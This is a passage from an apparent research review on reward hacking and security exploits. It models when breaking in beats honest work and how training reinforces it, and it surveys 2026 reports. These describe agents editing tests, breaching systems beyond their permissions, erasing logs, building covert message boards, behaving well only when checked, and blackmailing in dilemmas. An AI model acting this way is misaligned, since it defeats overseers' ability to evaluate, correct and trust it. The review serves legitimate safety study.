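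Everitt and Hutter would prefer to remove the agent's reason for tampering by having it judge every possible future by its current reward function. In the grid game, such an agent would consider changing r and collecting rocks, but its current function gives a low score to a goal area full of rocks, so it would leave r unchanged. However, an agent that reasons this way and plans for changes to its reward may also try to stop its designers from correcting it. Everitt and Hutter describe a version that ignores the prospect of such changes and so has no reason to resist correction, but it may not protect its reward function from accidents either.

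This solution assumes that engineers can specify how the agent plans and let it consult its reward function. Under HFDT, the training method in Cotra's argument, the model learns whatever planning it does through training, so Magma's engineers would have no obvious place to insert the rule.

### Borderline cases

Models often change the reward process and breach their permissions at the same time, but they can do either without the other. The last three cases in this table are illustrations.

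| Case | Changes the reward process? | Goes beyond the agent's permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles to collect points | No | No |
| An agent weakens a test that it may edit and the scorer uses | Yes | No |
| An agent opens a protected answer key and submits the right answer | No | Yes |
| An agent alters its stored score without permission | Yes | Yes |

People often disagree about how to classify an agent's edits to test files. An agent that repairs software often has a good reason to edit tests, because a repair may need new ones. If it weakens a test to hide a failure, and the scorer relies on that test, it has tampered with the reward process, but it has not exploited a security vulnerability if the engineers allowed it to change the file. If they had told it to leave the tests alone but forgotten to lock them, that flaw in procedure would have let the agent make an unauthorised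 change, which fits Cotra's broad idea of a security hole. If the scorer uses its own protected copy of the tests, the agent's edit doesn't affect the reward process.

In the answer-key case, the agent breaks in, but the official channel still works. The evaluator receives a correct answer and marks it correct, with no information about where it came from. This would support Cotra's suspicion that a model might cross a security boundary to get reward, but it would be weaker evidence for her more specific idea that a model might bypass the evaluator or falsify the information the evaluator receives.

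Physical examples are no easier to classify. Krakovna and colleagues' examples of specification gaming include a simulated robot hand that fooled a human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Everitt and Hutter count a picture placed in front of a camera as input tampering, which they also call a type of gaming. They try to draw the line at changes outside the intended range, but someone still has to decide what the designers intended. For example, an agent may turn its head, even though this changes what the camera sees, but it should not cover the lens.

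A software flaw also doesn't always involve a security boundary. The robot that slid along the ground used a bug, but no permissions limited which laws of simulated physics it could use. Everitt and Hutter mention a stranger example, a flaw in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through ordinary play. An agent could in theory use it to take control of the program and set its own score while making only moves that the game accepts.

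The difference is least clear when a system influences people. A traffic system can satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two. Cotra's example of a bribed employee is much more clearly improper, because permission to edit rewards does not include authority to sell that access.

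An agent might also tamper with its reward without knowing it. The household robot in the shower corrupts its reward whether or not it understands sensors, and training would reinforce the habit either way. If it doesn't understand them, it isn't playing the training game in Cotra's sense, but someone reading a log that shows an altered score may not be able to tell what the agent knew.

### One continuum or several problems

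One argument for placing ordinary reward hacking and security exploits on a single continuum is that the training score doesn't show whether a model did good work, stumbled on a loophole or forged a record. Everitt and colleagues could describe all of these with one corruption function, and Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Keeping the categories together is also practical, because some later experiments suggest that a habit of exploiting small loopholes can grow into a willingness to exploit larger ones. If so, developers who dismiss the small ones as harmless will miss an early warning.

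Ordinary reward hacking and the exploitation of security vulnerabilities need different fixes, often by different people. Someone who designs rewards can stop a boat in a racing game from circling for points, while an engineer who controls access to a database can protect the scores stored there. Developers who treat both as the same problem might keep improving their tests and leave the stored scores open to tampering.

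Tampering can also make an agent harder to correct. When an agent finds a loophole, people can notice the bad result and give feedback that discourages it, which is why Everitt and Hutter consider continuous feedback a promising remedy for gaming. This remedy fails if the agent can change the feedback or the evidence people base it on. Anyone who watched the race could see what the boat was doing, but an evaluator who reads only an edited log may see nothing suspicious.

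Reward hacking plausibly develops along a continuum, from ordinary specification gaming to security exploits, since the same training pressure acts throughout. The many known examples of specification gaming show that agents find unintended routes to reward, but they don't bear directly on Cotra's security prediction unless the model exceeded its permissions to reach the records or people that determine its reward.

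## When breaking in would pay more than doing the task

A model that could access its reward records might have no reason to change them, because it may get more reward by doing the task. Whether breaking in would yield more depends on how likely the model is to succeed at the task honestly, how likely people are to catch it breaking in, and how severely they would respond.

### An illustration with two choices

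Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a task is worth a reward of 1. A model that works honestly succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets 0, so its average reward is p. It could instead break in and alter its score. The break-in always works, and earns 1 if nobody discovers it. With probability d somebody does, and the developers replace the score with −5. The average reward for breaking in is then:

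(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−5) = 1 − 6d

Breaking in pays better than honest work when 1 − 6d is greater than p, which means:

d < (1 − p) / 6

| Chance that honest work succeeds (p) | Breaking in pays if the chance of discovery is below | The same limit if a discovered break-in scores 0 instead of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 90% |
| 0 | 16.7% | 100% |

A model with a 90% chance of succeeding honestly has little to gain from breaking in and much to lose. On an impossible task, it gives up nothing by abandoning honest work, so breaking in is worthwhile at up to ten times the risk of discovery. The −5 penalty is arbitrary, but changing it would change only how much risk is worth taking, and impossible tasks would still give the model the most reason to break in. If developers treat a discovered break-in as an ordinary failure, breaking in is worthwhile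 on an impossible task whenever it has any chance of going undetected.

Real break-ins can also fail. Suppose one works only half the time, and developers discover and penalise failed attempts as often as successful ones. On the impossible task, breaking in earns more reward on average than attempting the task if the chance of discovery is below 9.1%. On the task that the model would complete nine times out of ten, breaking in earns less on average, even with no chance of discovery.

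When a task is impossible, developers can reduce the incentive to break in by rewarding a model for correctly reporting that the task can't be done. If such a report earned 0.5, the limit in the first version of the illustration would fall from 16.7% to 8.3%. If it earned the full reward, breaking in would never earn more than reporting.

These calculations show which behaviour earns more reward, but a model may not choose that behaviour. It may never consider breaking in, or may misjudge its chances of success. It may also have learned not to exploit vulnerabilities.

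### Cotra's two reasons for expecting few break-ins

One of Cotra's reasons was the large penalty that might follow discovery. In the illustration, raising the penalty from 5 to 50 would lower the limit on an impossible task from a 16.7% chance of detection to about 2%. A large enough penalty could therefore make up for poor detection, as long as some break-ins are still detected.

But a model that can alter records may also be able to alter the evidence of what it did. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an incident, one of 44 documented by METR, in which an agent designed an exploit to erase itself afterwards so that checks for changed files would miss it. Developers who estimate the chance of discovery from the cases they have caught will tend to overestimate it.

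Her other reason was that ordinary ways of raising the score might take less time or computing power than breaking in. These include manipulation, so a break-in should be compared with the best alternative, honest or not. Suppose honest work succeeds 10% of the time, but a plausible, misleading answer gets full marks 80% of the time. Breaking in is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 3.3%, compared with 15% if honest work were the only alternative.

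If developers fix the weak tests and train their evaluators to spot misleading answers, but leave the stored scores exposed, breaking in becomes more attractive compared with the remaining options. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that agents often escalate when someone closes an easier route to cheating. For example, when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Rogero infers much of this escalation from separate incidents involving different models and tests, so the evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish how often closing a small loophole leads to a serious break-in.

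### Which score the model cares about

Suppose developers have a 1% chance of noticing a break-in before the episode ends, and a further 19% chance of finding it in a later audit and changing the score to −5. A model that cares only about its score at the end of the episode faces a 1% risk, so it would expect a higher score from breaking in than from attempting a task it completes nine times out of ten. A model that cares about the score left on record after all corrections faces a 20% risk, so it would expect a higher score from attempting even an impossible task than from breaking in.

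Later audits can therefore deter a model that looks ahead, but they also give it a reason to interfere with them. If the same model could reduce the later risk from 19% to 5% by altering the logs, its total risk would be 6%. Breaking in would then be the better choice again on an impossible task, and even on a task the model had a 50% chance of completing honestly. A short-sighted model would have no reason to alter the logs. It would break in more often and more carelessly, which would make it easier to catch.

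### Staged temptations

Developers could also set traps. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra considers giving Alex what looks like a chance to set every score on the evaluators' website to the maximum. Magma would penalise Alex for taking the chance and reward it for holding back or checking with a person. Cotra thought this would probably reduce fraud, theft and hacking, even in some cases where Alex could have got away with it, because Alex would sometimes mistake a real opportunity for a trap.

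The illustration suggests that traps could be quite effective. If one apparent opportunity in five is a trap, and Alex can't tell which, the chance of discovery is at least 20% even if nobody notices real break-ins, which is enough to make breaking in a bad choice when the task is impossible. For a task that Alex would complete nine times out of ten, it would be enough if one opportunity in 50 were a trap.

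Cotra thought Alex would gain more from breaking in than from doing the task when it found a security flaw through knowledge that no engineer at Magma had. Alex could be fairly confident that nobody had planted such a flaw as a test, and it could learn nothing from traps elsewhere about the risk of exploiting this one. She expected these opportunities to become more common as Alex did more research. People would have to keep up with everything Alex learned or find a way to read its intentions to remove them, and she thought research on the latter was at an early stage.

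The argument is strongest for a model that knows more than its developers about the computers it runs on. Even then, exploiting a flaw that the developers couldn't have planted as a trap may be risky. An engineer might notice that a score had changed or didn't match a backup, even without understanding how the model had changed it.

### Cheating on hard and impossible tasks

Researchers have since measured how often models cheat when a task is difficult or impossible to do honestly. They mostly test finished models, whose weights don't change with the result, so the experiments show habits the models learned in training but don't directly test the payoffs in the illustration. In most cases of cheating, the models also only weaken tests or copy answers, which is far less serious than a break-in.

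In June 2025, METR published an influential study of reward hacking by frontier models, the most capable of the time. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a LessWrong post about an attempt to repeat the work, METR found unusually high rates on RE-Bench, its collection of research engineering tasks. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work. In one method, a model tampered with the timing function so that the scorer would mismeasure its program's speed.

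METR also tried changing the instructions. In the results that Rogero reprints, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." It was 70% both when METR asked the model not to reward hack and when METR said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The rate was highest, at 95%, when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. None of these changes made the honest task easier or cheating more likely to be discovered, which may be partly why they had so little effect.

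In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested models more directly on impossible tasks. They took programming problems from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed one expected answer, so that a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions implied 4. In the other they kept the correct test and added a second that required a different result. They told models to follow the instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed every test had cheated.

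On 349 tasks based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of the time when two tests conflicted. It cheated far less on 103 self-contained programming puzzles, at 2.9% when one test expected a wrong answer. The conflicting tests probably measure cheating more reliably, since a model that sees only one strange test might conclude that it has misunderstood the instructions. In some cases, a model justified its code as compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it was making an excuse or was confused.

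The task's design greatly affected how much models cheated. On the software projects, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, though models also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Anthropic's Claude models had relied mainly on editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. This fits Cotra's suggestion that models will use an easy route where one exists.

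The most useful result for the incentive argument came when Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Some of the cheating by OpenAI's models evidently happened because they had to keep submitting answers to a task they could not complete honestly.

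Zhong and colleagues also tested whether other language models could detect the cheating from transcripts. These monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects. Even 42% is well above the 16.7% limit in the illustration, so an imperfect monitor could remove the incentive to cheat if every detection led to a penalty of −5. If a detected cheat merely scored 0, the incentive would remain on an impossible task. Zhong and colleagues gave the monitors intact transcripts, whereas Cotra worried about a model that could edit them.

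### Does harder work cause more cheating?

The closest test of the inequality is *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026). It gave 13 models tasks such as data processing and log analysis, each in a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same available shortcuts. Successful honest attempts needed a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

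All 13 models cheated more often on the hard tasks. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that cheated most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, an increase too small to be reliable by itself. Thaman's evidence is strongest across all the models together, and it supports the idea that a model can appear honest simply because its tasks are easy. A hard task might tempt a model because honest work is more likely to fail or because it takes more effort, and the evidence doesn't separate these two reasons.

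Effort mattered in some cases. In one task, doing the work honestly took about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two. In longer sequences of tasks, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step. Thaman's explanation is that models could check their work on the first four steps but couldn't see the criteria for the fifth. A model that can't tell whether its honest answer will pass has more reason to look for a surer way to pass.

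Zhong and colleagues found, however, that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy problems than on those of hard ones. This is consistent with the inequality, because none of the altered tasks could be solved honestly. The researchers suggest that a model may need to understand a large software project before it can cheat on it, so a harder task can also make cheating harder.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Cotra's prediction. It tested seven AI agents on three prediction tasks. Two contained a learnable pattern and a shortcut that improved the agent's score on public test data but failed on hidden data. The third contained only random numbers and coin flips, so no honest method could do better than chance. Agents cheated in 82.5% and 72.5% of attempts on the two learnable tasks, but in only 16.3% on the random one.

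Part of this gap comes from what Prasad and colleagues counted. On the random task, agents frequently read the test answers and used them to compare possible solutions, although the instructions forbade it. The judges, which were also language models, did not count this as cheating if the final solution didn't depend on the answers. The two judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a convenient shortcut in the data can lead a model to cheat more often than an impossible task does. Agents on the random task could also report that they had found no pattern.

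In this experiment, six of the seven agents showed in the large majority of their cheating runs that they recognised the shortcut or doubted the method, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the cheating. Explicitly warning the agents against such shortcuts reduced the overall cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

### Other measurements from 2026

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, though less often in some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the company's impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These rates can't be compared directly with the ImpossibleBench figures because the tasks and instructions differ.

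Difficult but possible tasks have also produced high rates of cheating. During METR's review of AI agents at four companies in February and March 2026, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one programming task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes this as the extreme case. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

METR (2026) then found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR removed the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the informative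 long tasks. That fits the idea that models cheat most where honest work is least likely to succeed. Sol also did more than exploit weak tests. It hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a protected test suite, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the answer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more serious case in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leaked information, but believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure design.

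This is much closer to Cotra's prediction than editing a test file, because the model tried to enter systems outside its task. But it is only one case, and the test itself required the model to hack within set limits. ExploitGym, a benchmark involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, also contained impossible tasks.

Every model AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes, though AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. When AISI asked the models about these attempts, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, so developers can't rely on a model's own account to make cheating more likely to be discovered.

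### Models have become better at finding openings

How often a model could break in depends on its skill as well as the company's security, because it can't exploit a flaw it doesn't recognise. By mid-2026 frontier models could find and exploit many flaws that earlier models would have missed.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reviews several independent tests in which models found vulnerabilities in real software and used them against realistic systems. In AISI's simulation of a corporate network, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the whole network, a task AISI estimated would require several working days from human experts. Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills, found that Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting its benchmark. On another benchmark,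 a Mythos model built one browser attack more reliable than the best earlier human attempt.

A model that is better at finding and exploiting security flaws has more opportunities to break in, fails less often when it tries, and may also find ways to avoid discovery. But a more capable model will complete more of its tasks honestly, which reduces the incentive to break in unless developers give it harder tasks, as they usually do.

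Defenders can use the same models. Epoch AI expects that the most capable ones have so far done more good than harm for cybersecurity, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to them, and cites a large increase in serious flaws that people have reported and fixed. Ordinary precautions also help. Thaman reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring system and checking intermediate steps, with almost no loss in task success. The original setup resembled those of common public benchmarks, so many developers may still have easy improvements to make.

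Such precautions work against known shortcuts but do less against flaws the developers don't know about. The 2026 results make it much easier to imagine a model finding such a flaw than it was when Cotra wrote. The flaws that models found in tests were mostly in browsers, networks and other software outside the reward process. But companies build their training systems from ordinary software too, and the faults Yan and colleagues found at Amazon took no special insight to exploit.

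## How training can reinforce a break-in, and whether penalties undo it

A model will rarely try to break in unless its training has encouraged it to, however much it could gain. Cotra's third claim was that the reward from a successful break-in reinforces the behavior, and her fourth was that later penalties may not remove the motive. Both claims are about the update, the last step of the reward process.

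### What one success does to the odds

Many training programs use a policy-gradient method. After an attempt, the program adjusts the model's weights to make the actions it took more likely, and a higher reward leads to a larger adjustment. If the reward is negative, the program adjusts the weights to make those actions less likely.

As an illustration, imagine a model that can only do honest work or break in. A single adjustable number determines its choice. This is the log-odds of a break-in, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model breaks in. After a break-in, the update is:

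change in log-odds = step size × reward × (1 − p)

The last factor is the rate at which the logarithm of p rises with the log-odds.

At first the model breaks in once in 1,000 attempts, so p is 0.001 and the log-odds are about −6.9. Then one attempt includes a break-in and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by about 1, to −5.9, and p rises to about 0.0027. Break-ins are still rare, but they are almost three times as likely as before. If later ones succeed too, these increases compound.

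| Rewarded break-ins so far | Probability of a break-in | Average attempts until the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 369 |
| 2 | 0.73% | 137 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 51 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 20 |
| 5 | 12% | 8 |
| 6 | 25% | 4 |
| 8 | 56% | 2 |

The first break-in takes 1,000 attempts on average. The next seven take fewer than 600 in total, and after that the model breaks in more than half the time. A step size of 1 is unrealistically large. With a step size of 0.01, the first success would raise the probability only from 0.1% to 0.101%. The model would need roughly a hundred times as many successes to reach the same probability, but the growth would follow the same curve.

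### Reinforcement depends on what honest work earns

The table assumes that honest work never earns anything. In fact, each rewarded honest attempt lowers the log-odds of a break-in by step size × reward × p. At the start that is only 0.001, but the model makes 999 honest attempts for every break-in, and if they all earn 1, together they cancel the break-in's effect. Averaged over attempts of both kinds:

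average change in log-odds = step size × p × (1 − p) × (reward for breaking in − average reward for honest work)

If honest work succeeds nine times out of ten, the habit of breaking in grows a tenth as fast as it would on a task that can't be done honestly. It has no tendency to grow when honest work always succeeds. Likewise, when a training method compares several attempts at one task, a break-in gains an advantage only if some of the other attempts fail.

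Cotra's description of a break-in as "self-reinforcing" is right about a single rewarded act, but over a whole training run it holds only where breaking in earns more reward than the model's other options. That is most likely on tasks the model can't do honestly. Impossible tasks, which only reveal a habit of cheating when used in a test, can therefore create one when used in training.

Cotra wrote that the update would strengthen whatever had moved Alex to attempt the break-in. The two-action model represents this as one number, but a real break-in involves a long series of choices, such as refusing to give up, searching the machine for anything useful and deciding that a doubtful step is probably acceptable. The update makes all of these choices more likely, which could affect the model's behaviour on tasks where there is nothing to break into.

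### OpenAI's training runs from May 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, agents had exploited flaws in its own systems during training. In its technical report on that attack, OpenAI says the activity grew out of tasks it had accidentally made impossible.

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. After reasoning at length, it tried to get online through Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. Four days later, an agent in another run was missing a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By May 13, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were using Artifactory as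 a shared message board.

The agents wrote these notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, so the board required no break-in. By May 26, agents had exploited a vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information that others had posted on the board. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity around that time, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

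These events show what agents tried, but not which attempts earned a reward. OpenAI gives two other examples from training in which the model did earn one. In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test from outside but was not allowed to see. It exploited a vulnerability in the setup to obtain the original and copied it into its submission. The submission received a positive reward, and OpenAI states that training then reinforced the behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, quotes reasoning in which the agent considered whether there was "a grading integrity issue" and concluded that it only needed to solve the task.

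In the other example, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time, which also earned a positive reward.

As in the earlier case of the protected answer key, both agents exceeded their permissions but received their reward through the official channel. Training therefore rewarded a security breach even though neither agent altered its reward records or bypassed the evaluator.

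OpenAI also found attempts to erase or falsify logs. None of the observed attempts changed what the graders or monitors saw, so they can't have raised a score directly. But one score often covers everything an agent did in an episode. If a model tried to falsify a log during training and the episode earned a reward for some other reason, the update would have made the model more likely to repeat the attempt along with its other actions, at least until enough other episodes showed that the attempt made no difference.

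### Did the updates cause the increase?

After the July attack, OpenAI used automated monitors to search its models' written reasoning in earlier training runs. One of these runs contributed to Internal Model 1 (IM1), the research model that led the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system outside their tasks. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing data with another agent, became much more frequent.

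The third claim predicts this, but OpenAI compared earlier and later stages of a single run, and it describes no second run in which these acts earned no reward. Agents could read what others had posted on the message board, so later agents might have broken in more often even if training had taught them nothing. The model was also becoming generally more capable, which would make it better at finding openings. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors with hindsight to find this kind of behaviour, so they are good at detecting it but less useful for judging how common it is compared with other misconduct.

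A better test would be to retrain the model from an earlier saved copy, with break-ins scored as failures. If break-ins still became more frequent, reinforcement would not be the main cause.

OpenAI states outright that training reinforced the theft of the library and the use of improvised channels between agents. It is less certain about the later effects. It says the use of these channels "likely" made it easier for agents to think of using Artifactory as a message board later, and that reinforcement of the probing "may have contributed" to IM1's use of similar techniques in the cybersecurity tests that led to the July attack. No outsider has confirmed this account of the training runs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covers the July attack but not the earlier events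 in training.

The disclosure shows that OpenAI's training rewarded some break-ins, and a policy-gradient update makes rewarded actions more likely. These updates are a plausible explanation for the increase over the whole run, but the disclosure only suggests that they caused it.

In early July, OpenAI cleared the message board, removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), covering OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the company thought it had fixed the problem and resumed training. According to OpenAI's own reports, it resumed cybersecurity evaluations. Agents soon built a new board by different means. They ran on IM1, which OpenAI had trained while the old board and its route to the internet were available, and the repairs had not changed the model's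 weights.

### What a penalty does

Penalties are meant to change the model itself, and in the illustration they do so very effectively if the model treats all situations alike. After one success, the model breaks in with a probability of 0.27%. If it breaks in again and the developers catch it and give it a reward of −5, its log-odds fall by almost 5. The probability drops to about 0.002%, or one in 54,000, far below where it started. One penalty cancels about five successes, so on an impossible task the habit shrinks as long as developers catch more than one in six break-ins, the same 16.7% limit at which breaking in stops being worthwhile.

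Now suppose the model has separate log-odds of breaking in for situations where developers check for break-ins and situations where they don't. Its probability of breaking in starts at 0.1% in both. It then breaks in once where nobody checks and gets a reward of 1, and once where somebody does and gets a reward of −5.

| | Where developers check | Where nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
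| Model treats both alike, after one success and one penalty | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Model tells them apart, after the same two events | 0.0007% | 0.27% |

The penalty doesn't affect break-ins that developers don't discover. After eight undiscovered successes, this model would break in more than half the time when nobody was checking, but only about once in 150,000 attempts when somebody was. Developers who relied on their checks would think they had solved the problem.

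Once penalties had made break-ins very rare in checked situations, they would have little chance to correct the model further, because training can penalise only what the model actually does. Each undetected success, by contrast, would be rewarded, which brings the next one sooner.

Real models fall between these extremes. The same weights shape a model's behaviour everywhere, so a penalty in one situation will usually affect others at least partly. In the illustration, a penalty of 5 would cancel one undiscovered success if a fifth of its effect carried over to unchecked situations. Cotra's fourth claim therefore depends on how completely the model learns to distinguish checked situations from unchecked ones.

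If developers check 20% of attempts at impossible tasks, a model that always breaks in gets an average reward of −0.2, one that never breaks in gets 0, and one that breaks in only when nobody is checking gets 0.8. Training will therefore favour using any clue the model has about which attempts are checked.

### The final recorded reward

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra expected later penalties to teach Alex to pursue the "final recorded reward", the score left on record after all corrections, rather than to stop seeking reward. When developers revise an old score and train on the new one, they punish the break-ins they discovered, while the rest keep their high scores. A model that can predict which of its acts people will later discover therefore gets more reward than one that treats every break-in as equally dangerous. Cotra noted that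 some ways of grabbing reward might remain open because catching them would take more investigation than people were likely to do.

In a footnote, Cotra argues that Alex might pursue the final recorded reward even if it ultimately wanted something else. For example, if Alex wanted to discover all the secrets of the universe, future models that resembled it would improve its chances, and a very high reward would make such models more likely. So a model that behaves well whenever people might correct its score may be protecting some other goal, and its behaviour would look much the same as if it wanted the reward itself.

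One objection is that early penalties might have a lasting effect. While Alex was still weak, it would be clumsy at cheating, and Magma would catch and penalise it. Alex might come to dislike clever tricks in general, and this habit might persist once it could get away with them. Cotra compares this to how adults teach children not to steal while the children are still easy to catch. Most of those children grow up unwilling to steal even when nobody would know.

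Cotra was not persuaded, because early training might instil a different attitude that happened to earn reward, such as curiosity. She also doubted that a dislike of cheating would survive if cheating kept earning high reward. She thought the comparison with a child was misleading because Alex would already have read many research papers about reinforcement learning before its own began, so it might start pursuing reward almost at once.

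The first reply depends on how often the model has an opportunity to break in. In the illustration, a dislike of cheating that reduced break-ins to one in a million attempts would prevent most of the successes that could weaken it. But companies train on such a large scale, with Amazon using millions of sandboxes, that even a one-in-a-million act could happen several times during a project. A strong early aversion could delay reinforcement for a long time, but developers would still have to find and penalise most of the break-ins that did happen.

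### Lessons that carry over, and lessons that don't

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far a lesson carries over, though for a different kind of misconduct. They placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In a typical case, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

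They first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very like the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

Next they used the same kind of situation but had the assistant explain why the misconduct would be wrong. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much training text lowered it to about 1%. The explanations evidently helped more than examples of good conduct alone.

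A third set of transcripts worked as well as the largest of these, though it had about a twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma in which they might reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The assistant gave a careful answer based on the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude, which describes Claude's intended character and values. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

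Training on situations like the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained to give advice did best. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations like the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

This resembles the illustration's model that tells situations apart, though the researchers don't suggest that Sonnet 4.5 was waiting until nobody was watching. A model can fail to apply a lesson in a new setting without intending to deceive. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why it failed to prepare them for work with tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the story gave the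 AI a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on written material about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. When they made some of the safety training more varied by adding descriptions of tools, misconduct in the dilemmas fell faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Cotra had doubted that more varied training would solve the problem. She thought it might make Alex less certain about its situation, but might also give it more practice at working out how to earn reward in unfamiliar situations.

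These results make her fourth claim more convincing for some remedies than for others. A penalty for one kind of break-in is more like the narrow training, which did little outside the cases it covered. But the results also show that explaining the reasons for good behaviour in training can change how a model acts in situations very unlike the training examples, so developers have better options than penalising each break-in they find.

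Most of these experiments trained models to imitate good responses. The researchers say rewards based on the same situations had similar effects, but they did not reward a model for breaking in and then try to reverse that behaviour. The later reinforcement learning also took place in environments designed to teach harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would survive training that rewarded cheating. The researchers say they don't believe these methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

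Such results may also be misleading, as Cotra anticipated, because a capable model that learns what safety tests look for will pass new tests as well as old ones, and its behaviour will appear to have improved everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by using models initially trained before the blackmail scenario was published, but the models could still have recognised that a situation was artificial.

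OpenAI has found that good behaviour can depend heavily on the setting. After the July attack, it built a test of how often a model would compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. Some of those instructions may have told the model where the limits were, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had learned to misbehave only in research settings. But a developer who tested the model only as customers use it would have missed almost all of the problem.

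Behavior rewarded in training can also carry over to situations where it isn't allowed. OpenAI trains some agents to work together using a collaboration tool, and it believes this is why agents without the tool began to look for other ways to communicate.

### Slowing reinforcement learning

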